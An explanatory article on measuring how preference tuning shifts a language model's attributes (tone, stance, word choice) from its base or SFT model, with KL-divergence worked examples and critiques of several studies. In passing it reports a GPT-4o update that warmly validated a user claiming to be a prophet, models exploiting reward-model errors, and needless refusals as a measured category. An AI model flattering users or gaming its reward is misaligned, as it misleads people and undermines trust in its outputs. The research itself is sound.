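# Measuring how preference tuning shifts a language model's attributes away from its base model

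## What preference tuning changes and what is measured

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. Most of its training consists of predicting existing text. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) defines preference tuning by its use of explicit preference signals rather than likelihood alone.

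Preferred responses tend to differ from rejected ones in several ways at once. They may be more accurate, but also longer, more formal or more encouraging. Training on the comparisons can make all of these traits more common, so a developer who wanted more helpful answers may also get a model with a different tone. Measuring this change requires a second model for comparison and a way to measure tone.

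### From base model to preference-tuned model

Pretraining takes a network with random parameters and trains it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at billions or trillions of examples. The result is the base model, which continues the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009.

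Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the base model's next-token training on selected pairs of instructions and good responses. The resulting SFT model answers a question where a base model might reply with more questions of the same kind. According to Lambert, the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 such pairs, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

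Preference tuning usually starts from the SFT model and trains it on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. SFT trains the model to imitate a single response token by token, while a comparison concerns whole responses and also indicates what to avoid. Tülu 3 used roughly a million of these comparisons.

Many pipelines also include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs the model's code. The order of stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, preference tuning and then verifiable rewards, while Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before preference tuning and a final alignment stage after it. The eight-stage recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) ends with preference tuning, which it uses for qualities that no program can check. *What Broke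 & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work. A comparison between a released model and its base model therefore mixes the effects of several stages. Separating those effects requires the intermediate checkpoints, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released for each stage in *Olmo 3*.

### The objective and the price of moving

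Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older of the two main methods. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it in three phases, of which SFT is the first. In the second, the SFT model produces pairs of responses, people choose between them, and developers fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. In the third phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

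$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* a response, *r* the reward and π the model in training. The model π_ref is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the SFT model. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, measured by the KL divergence, which is an average log ratio of probabilities. The next part of this section gives a numerical example of the KL divergence.

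The constant β sets how much reward the objective subtracts for a given amount of that movement. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward model gives 1 to a formal response and 0 to any other, and that 20% of the reference model's responses are formal. The objective's exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With the preferences unchanged, the optimal model's share of formal responses is 29% when β is 2, 40% when β is 1, and above 99.9% when β is 0.1.

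Developers accept this tradeoff because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, and because the penalty preserves variety in the model's responses. Without the penalty, the model can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors, a risk that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes.

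Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. The exact solution expresses the best model in terms of the reward, and the equation also runs backwards: the reward equals β times the log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a formula for the probability of each human choice that contains only the two language models. Training then minimises

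$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

over the dataset, where *y_w* is the preferred response, *y_l* the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. At the start the two models are identical and the formula gives every choice a probability of 50%. If training makes the preferred response 1.5 times as likely as it was and the rejected one half as likely, then with β at 0.1 the figure rises to 52.7%. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight.

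The equivalence holds in theory, for a model flexible enough to represent the exact solution. For real networks, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO can reverse the order of preferences or even lower the average reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that either method can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the language model is the weaker part. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, and Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both often falls, with the rejected response's falling further. The lost probability moves to other responses, possibly of kinds that appear nowhere in the preference data. How much this matters in practice is not well known, but it is a reason to look at the tuned model's actual responses rather than infer the change from the dataset.

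### Attributes, shares and the KL divergence

An attribute is a property of a response that someone can count or label, such as length, tone or stance. Take formality, with two categories, formal and not formal. The attribute distribution of a model is the share of its responses, over a stated set of prompts, that falls in each category. For a model *M* and a category *a*,

$$P_M(a)=\text{average over prompts } x \text{ of } \Pr\big[\text{label}(y)=a\big],\quad y\sim M(\cdot\mid x).$$

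The distribution of an attribute is defined for a particular set of prompts. The same model will have a different formality distribution on requests for cover letters than on requests for jokes.

The attribute shift is the tuned model's attribute distribution minus the reference model's. In the example used in the following sections, 20% of the reference model's responses are formal, compared with 40% of the tuned model's. The shift is therefore +20 percentage points for formal and −20 for not formal. The changes always sum to zero because the shares in each distribution sum to one. It is equally true that the share of formal responses doubled, but this sounds larger, so a careful report gives both models' shares to let readers calculate either figure.

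With two categories the shift is easy to read. With ten it is a list of ten numbers, and a divergence condenses the list into one. The KL divergence of a distribution *P* from a distribution *Q* is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

For each category, take the log of the ratio of the two shares, then average these logs using the shares of *P* as weights. With the tuned model as *P* and the reference model as *Q*, the formal category has a ratio of 0.40/0.20 = 2, whose natural log is 0.693. The other category has a ratio of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, whose log is −0.288. The weighted average is

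$$0.40\times 0.693+0.60\times(-0.288)=0.105 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

If someone sees only the labels and has to guess which model produced the responses, each response from the tuned model adds, on average, 0.105 nats of evidence for the right answer. Starting from even odds, it takes about 22 such responses to reach odds of ten to one.

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Its value depends on the order in which they are compared, so a report has to state the order. When the share of formal responses rises from 20% to 40%, the divergence is 0.105 nats for tuned against reference and 0.092 nats for reference against tuned. The divergence also doesn't show whether the share rose or fell. A fall from 20% to about 4.3% gives the same 0.105 nats, so the shares should always appear next to the divergence.

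The KL divergence in the training objective is the same formula applied to whole responses instead of two labels. Sorting responses into categories discards information, so the divergence between labels can never exceed the one between whole responses. The penalty does little to protect any single attribute, because a large change in one attribute can add little divergence. If tuning changes only the balance between formal and other responses, the divergence is 0.105 nats per response when the formal share doubles and log 5, or 1.61 nats, when every response becomes formal. The penalty limits the total shift from the base model, but which attributes shift depends on the reward.

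### Intended and unintended shifts

Some shifts are deliberate. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the response lengths in the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct to encourage concise answers. If the model's responses got shorter at that stage, the tuning worked as intended.

Preference tuning can also change a model in ways its developers did not intend. Lambert compares the answers of two Tülu 3 models to the same question, one trained through SFT and the other further trained with DPO. The SFT model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO model gave similar information in a longer answer with numbered points, bold headings and separate lists of applications and challenges, even though its developers had used a version of DPO that controls for length. This is only one prompt, but Lambert describes longer and more heavily formatted answers as a common result. He also describes an April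 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model warmly validated a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Preference data that gives too much weight to supportive answers can reinforce this sort of agreement.

Repeated rounds of preference tuning can make an unintended shift grow. In online preference learning, the model generates new responses in each round, a judge picks the better ones, and training continues on the result. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to infer which features of style, tone and content the trained models favoured. Over the rounds, the distribution of these features moved steadily away from that of the initial DPO model. The researchers attribute this to a feedback loop in which the judge picks responses with a feature the model already favours, and training on those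 responses makes the model favour it more.

You need a record of what the developers were aiming for to tell whether a shift was intended, because a rise in formality from 20% to 40% is the same measurement whether or not anyone planned it.

Developers usually report the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned model's response to the reference model's. The win rate gives very little information about which attributes changed or by how much. Suppose a judge always prefers a formal response to an informal one and otherwise chooses at random. In the running case, if the two models' responses are formal independently of each other, only the tuned model's response is formal on 32% of prompts, and only the reference model's is on 12%. The judge splits the remaining 56% evenly, so the tuned model wins 60% of the time without improving in anything except formality. An increase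 in accuracy with no change in tone could produce the same win rate. If the judge were instead indifferent to tone, the win rate would be 50% despite the same 20-point shift in formality.

Lambert reports that preference tuning has produced large gains on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard judged by a language model, without proportional gains on Arena, where users compare anonymous responses. Length bias became common enough that AlpacaEval's developers added a correction for it.

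### The steps of a measurement

Measuring a shift directly takes six steps, which *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. The researchers measured how training changes a model's stance on topics such as immigration, and concluded, among other things, that SFT sets most of that stance.

1. Choose the reference model. Bhatia and colleagues compared the start and end of each stage, so the SFT model was the reference for preference tuning. It need not be the model that appears in the training penalty, and a report has to name it.
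2. Fix the prompts and the sampling. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and drew five responses to each, which makes 2,750 responses per model. They also fixed the maximum length and the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens.
3. Define the attribute and its categories, preferably before reading any responses. Theirs was the stance towards the topic: support, neutral or oppose.
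4. Label the responses. GPT-4o did this, and Bhatia and colleagues used the probabilities it gave to the three labels in place of a single verdict. They averaged these over the five responses to a question, then over the questions on a topic.
5. Compare the two distributions. They subtracted one from the other, stance by stance, which preserves the direction of each change. A divergence adds a single figure for the whole distribution.
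6. Check the result. They read 100 of the labelled responses themselves and found GPT-4o's labels consistent with human judgement. A second check is to run the whole procedure on two samples from the same model. The divergence will not be exactly zero, and the value that comes out is the noise floor, below which a reported shift means nothing. Sample size matters a good deal here: with 100 independent responses from each model, the 20-point shift in formality has a standard error of 6.3 points, and with 1,000 it has one of 2.

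## Choosing the reference model and isolating the preference stage

An attribute shift is a difference between two models, so it depends on the reference model as much as on the tuned one. Suppose 35% of a base model's responses are formal, SFT lowers the share to 20%, and preference tuning then raises it to 40%. The shift is +20 points relative to the SFT model and +5 points relative to the base model. Both figures are correct, but someone comparing only the base and final models would conclude that training had barely changed the model's tone.

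The signed changes add up across stages, since −15 and +20 make +5, but divergences don't. In this example the KL divergence is 0.054 nats for the SFT model against the base model, 0.105 for the tuned model against the SFT model, and only 0.005 for the tuned model against the base model. You therefore can't measure the effect of preference tuning by subtracting the SFT model's divergence from the total.

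### What each comparison establishes

Comparing an assistant with its base model measures the combined effect of everything that happened after pretraining. This is the right comparison for asking how the two models differ, but it can't show which stage caused the difference. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.2-3B Base with Llama 3.2-3B Instruct to find words that preference tuning may have made more common. They acknowledge that the two models also differ in instruction tuning, safety training and training for tool use, but say that nobody has linked any of these to the overuse of words. Assuming that these other differences don't matter is reasonable as a starting point, but the assumption is weak because SFT data can change other attributes a lot.

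Comparing the tuned model with the SFT model isolates the preference stage if preference tuning started from that exact checkpoint and nothing else changed the model in between. The measured difference still includes the effect of training for longer on new prompts and responses. To isolate the effect of the preferences themselves, you need a control, such as a second run on the same pairs with the labels reversed.

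Comparing earlier checkpoints from the same stage shows when a change happened. In online training, the penalty's reference model may change from round to round, so a report should pick one fixed checkpoint for comparison and name it.

Comparing a model with human text instead of its base model measures whether it uses a word, or takes a tone, more often than people do. This comparison can't identify which training stage caused an excess, because the base model may already differ from human writers. A shift away from the base model also doesn't mean the result is unlike human writing, since tuning could have corrected a fault. The two references happened to agree closely in Juzek and Ward's study. Of 814 words that Llama Instruct used significantly more than Llama Base, 813 were also significantly more common than in the human originals.

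### Matching prompts, decoding and length

Both models have to respond to the same prompts under the same sampling settings, or the measured difference will include the effect of the settings. Even an identical length limit can distort the comparison. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, stopped every response at 256 tokens. A model that sets out both sides of an argument before giving its verdict may reach the limit first, and a labeller will probably record a neutral stance. If preference tuning makes responses longer, the limit will cut off more verdicts from the tuned model than from the SFT model, and truncation will cause some of the apparent move towards neutrality. Reporting the share of each model's responses that reached the limit can show how serious this is.

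The decoding method also affects the measurement. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one fixed response per prompt. This makes a result easy to reproduce, but it doesn't estimate the attribute distribution, which averages over randomly sampled responses. A model that writes formally in 40% of its samples for every prompt could, under greedy decoding, write formally for every prompt or for none. Bhatia and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which estimates the distribution at that temperature, but the distribution may differ at other temperatures.

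The prompt format is the hardest thing to match. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. A base model's training data may contain few or none of these markers, so it can respond poorly to them for reasons unrelated to the attribute being measured. If you remove the markers for both models, you test the chat model in a form that its users never see.

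Researchers have dealt with this in several ways:

- Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after the question for base models only.
- Juzek and Ward gave both models the same written instruction to continue an academic article, followed by the first half of an abstract.
- Ming and colleagues gave the base model the first half of an abstract with no instruction, which suits a model that continues text. The chat model received the same half together with a system message telling it to reply only with the continuation.

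None of these makes the two conditions equivalent. In one sample that Bhatia and colleagues print, the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model continues the question as a blog post, which argues that schools should teach children about gender identities and then invites readers to leave their views in the comments. A base model's stance therefore depends heavily on what kind of document the prompt resembles.

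Ming and colleagues added several controls for length and stray text. They prevented the models from stopping before 120 tokens, cut them off at 200, and blocked repeats of any four-token sequence. They then used GPT-4o-mini to delete conversational remarks and repeated loops from the models' texts, and cleaned the human text the same way. They compared short windows of equal length from the same relative position in all three texts. These steps make the word counts comparable, but a forced minimum length changes what a concise model would have written, and the cleaning removes openings such as "Certainly, here is", which another study may want to count.

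Running the tuned model in both the chat format and the base model's format, then comparing its attribute shares, gives a simple estimate of the effect of format. The weights are identical, so any difference comes from the prompt. If that difference is as large as the shift between the base and tuned models, the shift is not good evidence about training. Comparing the tuned model with its SFT model largely avoids this problem because both can use the same chat format.

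### Following one attribute through the stages

Bhatia and colleagues could compare stages directly because they trained the models themselves and saved checkpoints throughout. They started from base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion).

Their questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote on value-related subjects. Many of the prompts were statements, which GPT-4o rephrased as questions. The researchers grouped the questions by meaning, chose 11 topics on which people clearly disagree, removed questions that did not concern values, and drew the 550 test questions at random from the rest. They then applied the sampling and labelling described earlier to every checkpoint.

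The study uses two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in one stance's share between two checkpoints, *t* and *t′*:

$$M_s(t,t')=v_{t'}(s)-v_t(s),$$

where *v* is the average share of stance *s* on a topic. This is the attribute shift under another name. With *t* at the start of a training stage and *t′* at its end, it gives the contribution of that stage.

Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before a share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value in the stage. A drift time of 0.09 means the share had nearly reached its extreme after 9% of the steps. The measure is not very informative when the share hardly moves, because noise can then determine when the extreme occurs. For example, in one PPO run the support share on the death penalty changed by 0.00 and had a drift time of 1.00.

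SFT moved the stances quickly, and in different directions depending on the data. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points, while support fell by 12 points and opposition by 26. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of model-generated instructions and responses, changed the neutral share by only 1 point and raised support by 15. The WildChat change had a drift time of 0.09, roughly the first saved checkpoint, so it may have happened even sooner.

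The contents of the two datasets probably explain this. Bhatia and colleagues selected the WildChat and Alpaca items closest to their questions and had GPT-4o label them. It labeled 72.3% of the WildChat items neutral and 67% of the Alpaca items supportive. WildChat's responses come from GPT-3.5, which often declined to give opinions, and a model trained on them learns to do the same.

The neutral share on immigration rose by 38 points before preference tuning began. Someone who compared only the base and chat models could wrongly attribute that rise to preference tuning.

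### How small is "minimal"?

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the SFT models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for the last phase of RLHF. SimPO scores a response by its average log probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred response above the rejected one by a fixed margin. SimPO has no reference model in its loss, but measuring its shift still requires one, and here it is the SFT model.

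The changes in each stance's share after training on UltraFeedback were as follows.

| Method and stance | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| PPO, neutral | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| PPO, oppose | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| DPO, support | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO, neutral | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| DPO, oppose | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
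| SimPO, support | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| SimPO, neutral | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| SimPO, oppose | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

The researchers' description of the effect as minimal to none fits abortion under PPO, but not climate change, where SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. In the WildChat run, the largest change SFT itself made to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's stance on climate change was 0.25, in the neutral share. If the UltraFeedback runs started from that model, as the accompanying text suggests, SimPO reversed almost all of SFT's move towards neutrality on climate change.

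A change of 0.27 is also unlikely to be noise. Even if every question drew an all-or-nothing stance and the two models' stances were unrelated, the standard error of the difference over a topic's 50 questions would be only about 0.10. With that standard error, a change of 0.05 could easily be noise.

The direction of the changes also varied, even though the preference data was the same. PPO and SimPO moved responses from neutral to support, while DPO moved them mostly from neutral to oppose on immigration and climate. The paper's claim is broader than the table supports. In the table, preference tuning on UltraFeedback moved stance less than SFT did on some topics and about as much on at least one.

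### Preference data with a deliberate contrast

The researchers suspected that the standard datasets contain little information about stance. When they labelled the preferred and rejected responses, they found that the two usually took almost the same stance and differed more in length, tone or style. Training on a comparison between two supportive responses does little to make the model more or less supportive.

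To test this, they built a dataset with the missing contrast. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large chat model, wrote one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. In one set of runs the supportive response was always preferred, and in the other the labels were reversed. A plain comparison with the SFT model lacks this control. Both sets of runs use identical text, so any difference between them must come from the preferences, apart from the randomness of training.

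When the preference data favored support for immigration, DPO raised the WildChat-trained 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. Preference tuning can therefore move a model's stance a long way when the data consistently favors that stance.

The appendix shows that DPO with opposition preferred raised opposition to immigration by 0.46 and lowered support by 0.06, so the gap in support between the two DPO runs is 0.59. The main text wrongly gives 0.46 as the change in *support*, which would mean that training against immigration had made the model favour it.

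Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already favours but moves the model only partway towards one it disfavours. Their appendix doesn't support this as a general rule. On abortion, opposition rose by 0.90 when it was the preferred stance in the data, so it must have ended as the dominant stance. Support rose by slightly less, 0.84, when it was preferred. On six of the 11 topics, opposition rose more when preferred than support did when preferred. On the death penalty, one of the six, opposition rose by 0.81 and support by 0.30. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a stance that is already common has less room to grow.

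The abortion runs are also a real example of one stage hiding the effect of another. SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share by 0.73, and DPO with support preferred then lowered it by 0.86. Adding the two gives a change of only −0.13 from base model to final model, so comparing just those two models would have missed both large shifts.

The paper's explanation of DPO's β is doubtful. The researchers write that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference and a larger one permits more drift. But in the training objective, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference, so a larger β should mean less drift. They describe the effect correctly for PPO. For DPO, they refer to a plot of support shares at different settings but print no values. Because β also multiplies DPO's gradient, a small β may slow learning and could keep the model closer to the reference in a short run,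 but that would be a result of stopping early.

Learning rate also confounds the comparison between methods. According to the appendix, it was twenty times higher for DPO (10⁻⁵) than for PPO and SimPO (5 × 10⁻⁷). These are common settings for each method, so the experiment gives a fair idea of what a developer would get by following standard recipes, but it can't show how much of DPO's larger shift comes from the DPO objective. Learning rate alone can't explain the differences between methods, since SimPO moved the climate stance more than DPO did on UltraFeedback.

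PPO's stability may also depend on the starting model. In the appendix results for Alpaca-trained models, PPO with opposition preferred raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policy by 0.54. Those shifts would be large, but the Llama and Qwen tables list the same 198 drift magnitudes to two decimal places. Two different models would not produce identical values throughout, so at least one table must be wrong, and neither is reliable until the researchers correct the error.

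### Combining the base model with human text

Most people who want to measure a shift don't train the models themselves. They often have only the published base and chat models, with no checkpoints in between. Ming and colleagues designed the Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) score for this situation. It compares a chat model with both its base model and human text, and aims to find words that the chat model overuses because of training after the base stage.

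The researchers took 42,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, from the decade before ChatGPT's release. They split each abstract near its midpoint and had base and chat models from six families continue the first half. The real second half served as the human text. They then computed each word's prevalence, which is roughly the share of short text windows that contain it. Counting windows instead of occurrences stops a single document that repeats a word many times from dominating the result.

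Write *H*, *B* and *I* for a word's prevalence in the human text, the base model's text and the instruct (chat) model's text. The word's score is

$$\mathrm{TPS}=\min\{I-H,\;I-B\}-\max\{0,\;B-H\}.$$

Take a word with a prevalence of 0.02 in human text, 0.03 in the base model's text and 0.08 in the instruct model's. Its excess over human text is 0.06, and its rise from the base model is 0.05. The minimum keeps the smaller of these, 0.05. The base model already overused the word by 0.01, and the second term subtracts that:

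$$\min\{0.06,\;0.05\}-0.01=0.04.$$

However, the rise from base to instruct model was 0.05, so the score understates the change it is meant to measure. This happens because the formula subtracts the base model's overuse twice. Measuring the rise from *B* instead of *H* already excludes the base model's 0.01, and the last term subtracts another 0.01. Whenever *B* lies between *H* and *I*, the score simplifies to *I* − 2*B* + *H*.

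The effect is larger for words that the base model overuses more. If a word's prevalence is 0.02 in human text, 0.05 in the base model's output and 0.08 in the instruct model's, later training raised its use by 0.03, but the score is zero. TPS is therefore a conservative filter. A positive score means that the instruct model uses a word more than both people and the base model do, but the size of the score doesn't estimate how much later training added, and a score of zero doesn't rule out a change from later training.

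The score also depends on absolute differences in prevalence, which favours common words. The top of the combined ranking for all six families includes "to", "these" and "this", along with "furthermore", "additionally" and "crucial". Juzek and Ward ranked words by percentage increase, which favours rare ones. Their top word was "nuanced", which rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million. "Radar" also came near the top, up by about 2,590%, because a few of the abstracts were about radar and the instruct model's text stayed on that subject. In a corpus of about two million words, 0.6 per million is only one or two uses, so a single extra use in the baseline would change the percentage substantially.

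Ming and colleagues score a body of text by taking the root mean square of the scores of all its words. They divide the score of the instruct model's text by the score of the base model's text. This ratio exceeded 1 in all six model families, and was 1.73 for Falcon-3, 1.42 for OLMo-2, 1.41 for Gemma-3 and 1.19 for Llama-3.1.

A ratio above 1 is partly built into the method. Words get high scores because the instruct model uses them more, and the ratio then measures whether the same model's text contains more high-scoring words. Scoring fresh text would be a stronger test. Squaring also removes the sign, so a text's score can be high because of corrections as well as faults. Suppose a word has a prevalence of 0.02 in human text, 0.05 in the base model's text, and 0.02 in the instruct model's text. Training has corrected an overuse, but the word's score is −0.06, and its square is larger than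 that of the overused word in the worked example.

The rankings look stable, since they barely changed when the researchers varied the window length from 40 to 60 tokens or altered the random placement of the windows. A companion paper, *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026), pairs TPS with a separate Lexical Alignment Score, which identifies overuse, and reports that its findings also held on further data.

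Stability doesn't show which stage is responsible. TPS compares the base model with a chat model that has been through both SFT and preference tuning, despite the word "preference" in its name. Ming and colleagues say that the score can't separate the two stages or establish a cause. Falcon-3's higher ratio could reflect stronger preference tuning, different SFT data or a base model that is unusually good at continuing abstracts. For a family with published intermediate checkpoints, such as Olmo 3, the obvious remedy is to use the SFT model in place of *B*. Comparison with the human text would then show whether a word is overused, and comparison with the SFT model would show whether preference tuning made it more common.

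### Do people prefer the overused words?

If preference tuning makes certain words more common, people who compare responses should tend to choose texts that contain them. To test this, Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct write 500 short abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They kept abstracts between 90 and 110 words long and discarded any that contained the most notorious AI words, such as "delve" and "realm". They made 30 pairs from the remaining abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair came from the same keywords, but one had many of the words that Llama Instruct uses more than Llama Base and the other had few.

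The researchers recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire people for this kind of work. After excluding inattentive and implausibly fast participants, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

A preference this slight could still matter, because preference tuning can amplify a tendency that raters would hardly notice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.096. With β at 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the favoured text by exp(0.96), or about 2.6.

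The evidence for the tendency is weaker than it first appears. A chi-square test gives a significant result (p < 0.01), but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and they report a z value of 33.2. However, that value tests whether the average choice differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Testing against 50% with their figures gives a z value of about 1.5, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

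The result also varied with the words. When the word-heavy abstract contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this afterwards and suggest that the word may have stood out as a sign of AI writing. They also accept that the abstracts in a pair might differ in sentence structure or other features that accompany the words. The experiment makes it more plausible that preference tuning contributed to the difference between Llama Base and Llama Instruct, but it doesn't show how much of that difference arose at that stage.

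### Stand-ins for unavailable base models

Developers of many commercial models have never released a base version. In *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, Fadli (2025) used other releases as stand-ins for the missing base models. Fadli sorted responses into five categories, including helpful responses, appropriate refusals and needless refusals, and computed the KL divergence of the tuned model's distribution over these categories from the base model's. The divergence averaged 0.42 nats across four model families.

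Fadli compared a base model with its own published instruction-tuned version only for Llama 3. Fadli used Claude 3 Opus as the base for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the earlier Gemini 1.0 Pro as the base for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For GPT-4, Fadli compared gpt-4-base with gpt-4-turbo, a later release. Fadli acknowledges that the Claude and Gemini pairs show relative differences in alignment and not the effect of training after the base stage.

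The substitution can distort the figure in either direction. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro were finished chat models, so the comparison excludes any change that tuning had made to both models in a pair, which lowers the measured divergence. The models in a pair also differ in size, pretraining data and general ability, which can raise it. Averaging the four families doesn't necessarily cancel these errors, since they may not be equal and opposite.

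Fadli also estimated how quickly each "base" model's behaviour spread across the five categories in a simulated interaction. The rate was 0.013 nats per step for the Llama 3 base model, 0.012 for Claude and 0.013 for Gemini, although the last two were finished assistants standing in for base models. A measure that responded to tuning should have distinguished them from the untuned Llama model. The rate also can't have lasted for all 1,000 steps of the simulation, because it would have added 13 nats, and the entropy of five categories can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats.

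The 0.42 nats is therefore not an estimate of how far tuning moved any of these models from its base. Of these families, the method could provide such an estimate only for Llama 3, and it would cover SFT and preference tuning together.

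## Measuring the overall distance from output probabilities

Fadli's 0.42 nats compared how often two models' responses fell into five categories, so it could not register any change within a category. A language model also assigns a probability to every exact response, and those probabilities allow a comparison without categories. For a prompt *x*, the sequence-level KL divergence of a tuned model π from a reference model π_ref is

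$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where the sum covers every possible response *y*. Averaging over a set of prompts gives one figure for the two models. The RLHF objective penalises this same quantity.

Measuring the overall distance doesn't require a labeller, but it requires both models' token probabilities, which developers of closed models seldom publish in full. The two models must also share the same token vocabulary.

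### Why the divergence needs samples

We cannot compute the sum directly. A response can have any length, so the set of possible responses is infinite (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). Limiting responses to 100 tokens hardly helps, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of exactly that length.

The log ratio for one particular response is easy to compute, however. A model's probability for a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, including the probability of ending where the response ends. The log ratio is therefore a sum over tokens:

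$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The usual procedure is to sample responses from the tuned model, run both it and the base model over the same tokens, and average some function of their probabilities. The choice of function substantially affects the result.

### Four estimators

The plain Monte Carlo estimator averages the log ratio over *M* sampled responses. It is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true divergence. Its variance is that of a single response's log ratio, divided by *M*. Many log ratios are negative, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the divergence is never negative.

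The formality example shows how noisy this is. If the models differ only in how often they respond formally, 40% against 20%, the true divergence is 0.105 nats, and the standard deviation of a single log ratio is 0.48, more than four times as large. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the divergence takes about 2,100 responses.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many software libraries follow, calls this estimator k1 and compares it with two alternatives. Write ρ for the reference model's probability of a response divided by the tuned model's. Then

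$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

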